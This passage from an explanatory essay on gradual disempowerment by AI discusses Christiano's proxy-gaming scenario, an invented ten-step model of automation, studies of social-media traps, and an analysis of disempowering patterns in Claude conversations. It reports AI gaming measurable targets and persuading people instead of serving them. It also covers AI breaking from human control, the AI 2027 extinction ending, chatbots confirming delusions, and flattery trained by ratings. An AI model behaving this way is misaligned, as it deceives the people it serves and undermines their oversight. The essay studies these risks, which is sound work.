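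Voters would still choose who held office, but the winners would have less power to change what happened. AI would advise politicians on which laws to pass, draft the text and tell them what existing law meant. An oversight board could still ask questions, though it might need another AI system to understand the answers. Strikes and protests would lose force too, because AI could do the strikers' work and help the police stop unrest early.

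Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government responds with a generous basic income. People would have money again, but they would depend on the government for it, and the government would depend less on their taxes than it does today.

In the milder version of the scenario, incomes rise while people make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

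The least certain part of the argument is the claim that institutions will stop serving people they don't need. Pensioners do little paid work, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway has lived partly off oil for half a century and is still very democratic, although it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Scholars disagree about oil states in general. Michael Ross argued in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that oil wealth helps autocrats stay in power. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over many decades in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no sign that growing reliance on resources made them less democratic.

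Gradual disempowerment is less likely if votes and laws can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. Pensioners are an imperfect example of such protection, because they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tried to run a democracy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

### An earlier version of the argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a similar decline with a different cause. Christiano expected AI to be much better at reaching goals that are easy to measure than at doing what people really want. For example, a police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. If AI tries millions of strategies and keeps whatever lowers the number, it may well find ways to discourage reporting.

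For a while, people would spot these problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would also be chasing something measurable. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer. (He also described a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that seek influence break away from human control during a crisis.)

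Public approval is itself easy to measure. A government that used AI to raise its approval ratings might improve its services, or it might get better at persuading people that they had improved. If Christiano is right, growing satisfaction with AI-run services would be poor evidence that people still had any control over them.

### Ten reasonable steps

An invented example shows how a series of popular decisions could produce a result nobody wants. Suppose a country can hand work to AI in ten steps. Each step brings a visible benefit worth 2 points, such as faster refunds or lower taxes, but also gives up some control. The loss grows with each step, so step *k* gives up control worth 0.5 × *k* points.

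| Step | Benefit | Cost in control | Real total so far | Total that voters see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5.0 | −7.5 | 15.0 |

A voter who sees the full cost stops at step 4, where the benefit and the cost are equal, with a net gain of 3 points. Voters who think every step costs only 0.5 points, like the first step, approve all ten and lose 7.5 points overall while believing they have gained 15.

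Later steps could do more harm than early ones because the early steps leave other people in place to catch mistakes. If one department replaces its auditors with software, another department's auditors can still check the results, but nobody can do so once the last auditors have gone.

The example works only if the harm rises with each step and is hidden from voters. If the harm from each step really were 0.5, voters would be right to approve all ten. Nobody has measured this harm for any real government, so the example shows only that the result is possible.

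### Using things we would rather not have

People sometimes give up things they say they value for a small, immediate benefit. In 2014, undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could claim $100 worth of Bitcoin, and the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker used the giveaway to study privacy. They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered a free pizza to some of the students, chosen at random. *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017) reports that the pizza made students much more willing to hand over real addresses, including students who had said they cared about privacy.

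A friend's university email address isn't very private, so this doesn't prove that the students' concern for privacy was insincere. But the students got pizza by giving up their friends' privacy. Similarly, a welfare office that automates its decisions saves money, but claimants lose the chance to argue with a person.

Hidden costs aren't the only way to end up somewhere unwelcome. People can also see a cost clearly and be unable to avoid it alone. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, describe an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that tested this. The researchers asked what it would take for students to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, under different conditions. To encourage honest answers, they told students that some of the offers would be real. These are the averages for people who used each platform:

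| Who switches off for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| The student, while researchers ask others on campus to do the same | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part on campus | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. When the researchers asked people who wished the platforms didn't exist why they still used them, the most common answer was fear of missing out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the experiment, finds that the platforms' value turns negative once it includes the harm to people who don't use them. Looking only at what people would pay for access leaves out that harm and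 makes the platforms seem valuable.

The size of the effect depends on the question. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform when the whole campus could switch it off, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Taking a month's break with classmates differs from abolishing an app, and college students aren't representative of the wider population.

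Some uses of AI could be traps of this kind. A translator might wish that nobody used AI but use it anyway because her clients now expect the prices and speed of translators who do. Other uses are probably more like Maps, which Bursztyn and colleagues included for comparison. Only 5% of students wished that app didn't exist.

The experiment also gives some reason to hope that human direction can be kept. People caught in a trap have good reason to vote for limits, but someone has to offer them that vote. A law applies to everyone at once, so nobody has to miss out alone.

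### What people hand to chatbots

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the study's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write the original argument about gradual disempowerment.

The researchers used AI models to search for conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. In one pattern, people asked the chatbot what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message.

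Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed delusions or made things up, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. That would still be 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total, a figure the researchers assumed for illustration. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

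They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings were well below average only when people seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement. Often, these people regretted sending something the chatbot had written.

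This pattern fits the ten-step example fairly well, because people approved until they noticed the harm. But each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a chatbot that told them to make up their own minds. The AI models that sorted the conversations also made mistakes. Their severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

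Cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Most of these conversations were about people's private lives. Someone who lets a chatbot write to her boyfriend hasn't given up any say in how the country is run, so the study is better evidence about how easily people defer to AI than about what they would let a government hand over to it.

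### Will benefits win people over, or will there be a lasting backlash?

Some forecasters expect opposition to AI to give way. In two interviews with the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024, the researcher Carl Shulman described a future in which AI and robots do almost all work and the economy grows many times faster than today's. In that future, countries that held back would soon fall far behind the others economically and militarily. He also thought AI advisers could help governments make much better decisions if people had good reason to trust them. Both points suggest strong reasons to accept AI, although neither rests on evidence about public opinion.

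*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in April 2025 as one plausible story, describes a public backlash that doesn't last. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. In the darker of the two endings, AI systems that advise the government later manage job losses so skilfully, and politicians compensate workers so generously, that people are happy to let AI replace them. Their contentment doesn't protect them, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone.

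Carl Benedikt Frey, one of the economists who studied robots and the 2016 election, saw more potential for resistance. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he argued that British governments could side with factory owners against machine breakers because most workers had no political power. Today's workers can vote for politicians who promise to restrict a technology that threatens their livelihoods.

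Christiano expected something in between, with large popular movements for reform that mostly aimed at the wrong things. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, was far more pessimistic. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with the process most likely under way in the 2030s. That is one person's judgement, and other researchers would give very different numbers.

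The backlash against data centres in the 2026 elections fits Frey's argument better than it fits a smooth path to acceptance. It doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, in which people accept the change only after they receive the money. But workers who fear new technology seem more interested in slowing it down than in compensation, so generous payments might not win them over as easily as the scenario assumes. The best test would be a place where AI had already replaced many workers and the government had compensated them well, but no such place exists yet.

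### Would voters notice?

Real voters may be harder to fool than the ones in the ten-step example. Most Americans already say they fear losing control of AI. In the British experiment on government services, people felt less in control even after reading only about AI's benefits.

But software that replaces an auditor may be harder to oppose than a data centre, because it needs no building permit and makes no noise. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from automation to spend some of the money on lobbying and persuasion, which would make it harder for people to organise against the next step. Voters who do notice what is happening may choose the wrong remedy, such as a ban on data centres.

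Workers who are about to lose their jobs have good reason to warn the public. Associations of clinicians, for example, supported the American laws that reserve certain medical decisions for humans. Such warnings would grow weaker as AI replaced clinicians, because fewer of them would be left to speak up.

Governments could make the loss of human direction easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how complicated laws have become. A welfare office could publish how often its staff overrule the software and how many minutes they spend on each file. Figures like these would have revealed the problem with the Polish scoring system early.

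### Could people take the work back?

Poland eventually abolished its scoring system. If governments can always do the same, losing control by accident is much less serious, because voters can correct the mistake when they discover it.

Poland's was an easy case, though, because the system was simple and the clerks who had done the work before were still in their jobs. After ten years of automation, an office might have to hire and train people in a profession that no longer exists.

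In the ten-step example, undoing the last six steps would give up 12 points of benefits and recover 22.5 points of control, a net gain of 10.5 points if going back caused no losses of its own. But if retraining and disruption took away 2 points for each step undone, undoing step 10 would gain 1 point, undoing step 9 would gain half a point, and undoing step 8 would gain nothing. A fully informed public would therefore stop at step 8, with a total of −6, even though everyone would have preferred to stay at step 4 in the first place.

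Voters could avoid this by paying to keep a return to human processing possible, for instance by having staff process a random tenth of all claims by hand. The office would save less money, but its staff would keep their skills, and it could compare their decisions with the software's.

### Could AI make citizens stronger?

AI can also give people influence they never had. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot what her lease means and challenge an unfair eviction. A small campaign group can read a 900-page budget in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates, systems that would argue for a person's interests and keep up with other AI.

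Whether this leaves citizens stronger overall depends on whether the other side has AI too. If the landlord and the tenancy court also use it, the tenant may write a much better appeal and still have no better chance of winning. She also needs an assistant that tells her when her case is weak. Ratings of conversations with Claude suggest that people often prefer one that agrees with them, and a company that trained its product to earn thumbs-up ratings could end up selling assistants that flatter their users. Anthropic's researchers tested one model used to train Claude and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers.

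Researchers could test the hopeful view that AI strengthens citizens. If it does, people who use AI should win more appeals and change more council decisions than similar people who don't, and they should keep that advantage once officials use AI too.

### Does competition leave any choice?

Competition might override the public's wishes, which the objections so far assume will decide the outcome. A country that kept people in charge of its economy and army could fall behind one that didn't, and Christiano expected this to happen to states that "put on the brakes". Kulveit and colleagues think that limits on AI would mostly delay the loss of human direction, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason companies have to get around it. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing that loss.

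If they are right, voters could oppose every step and still lose control, so arguing about whether they accept AI misses the point. But agreements can limit competition. Governments have banned chemical weapons and phased out the gases that damaged the ozone layer, though they gave up much less in both cases than they would by forgoing advanced AI. Within one country, a law that requires human review applies to every firm, so no firm loses customers to a domestic rival by obeying it.

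The pressure is also much stronger in some places than others. An investment fund that waits for a person to approve each trade will lose money to faster funds within days, and an air force may feel it can't wait either. A benefits office has no such rivals, because claimants can't take their claims to another country's office. If it drops its human reviewers, it does so to save money, and voters can decide to keep paying for them.
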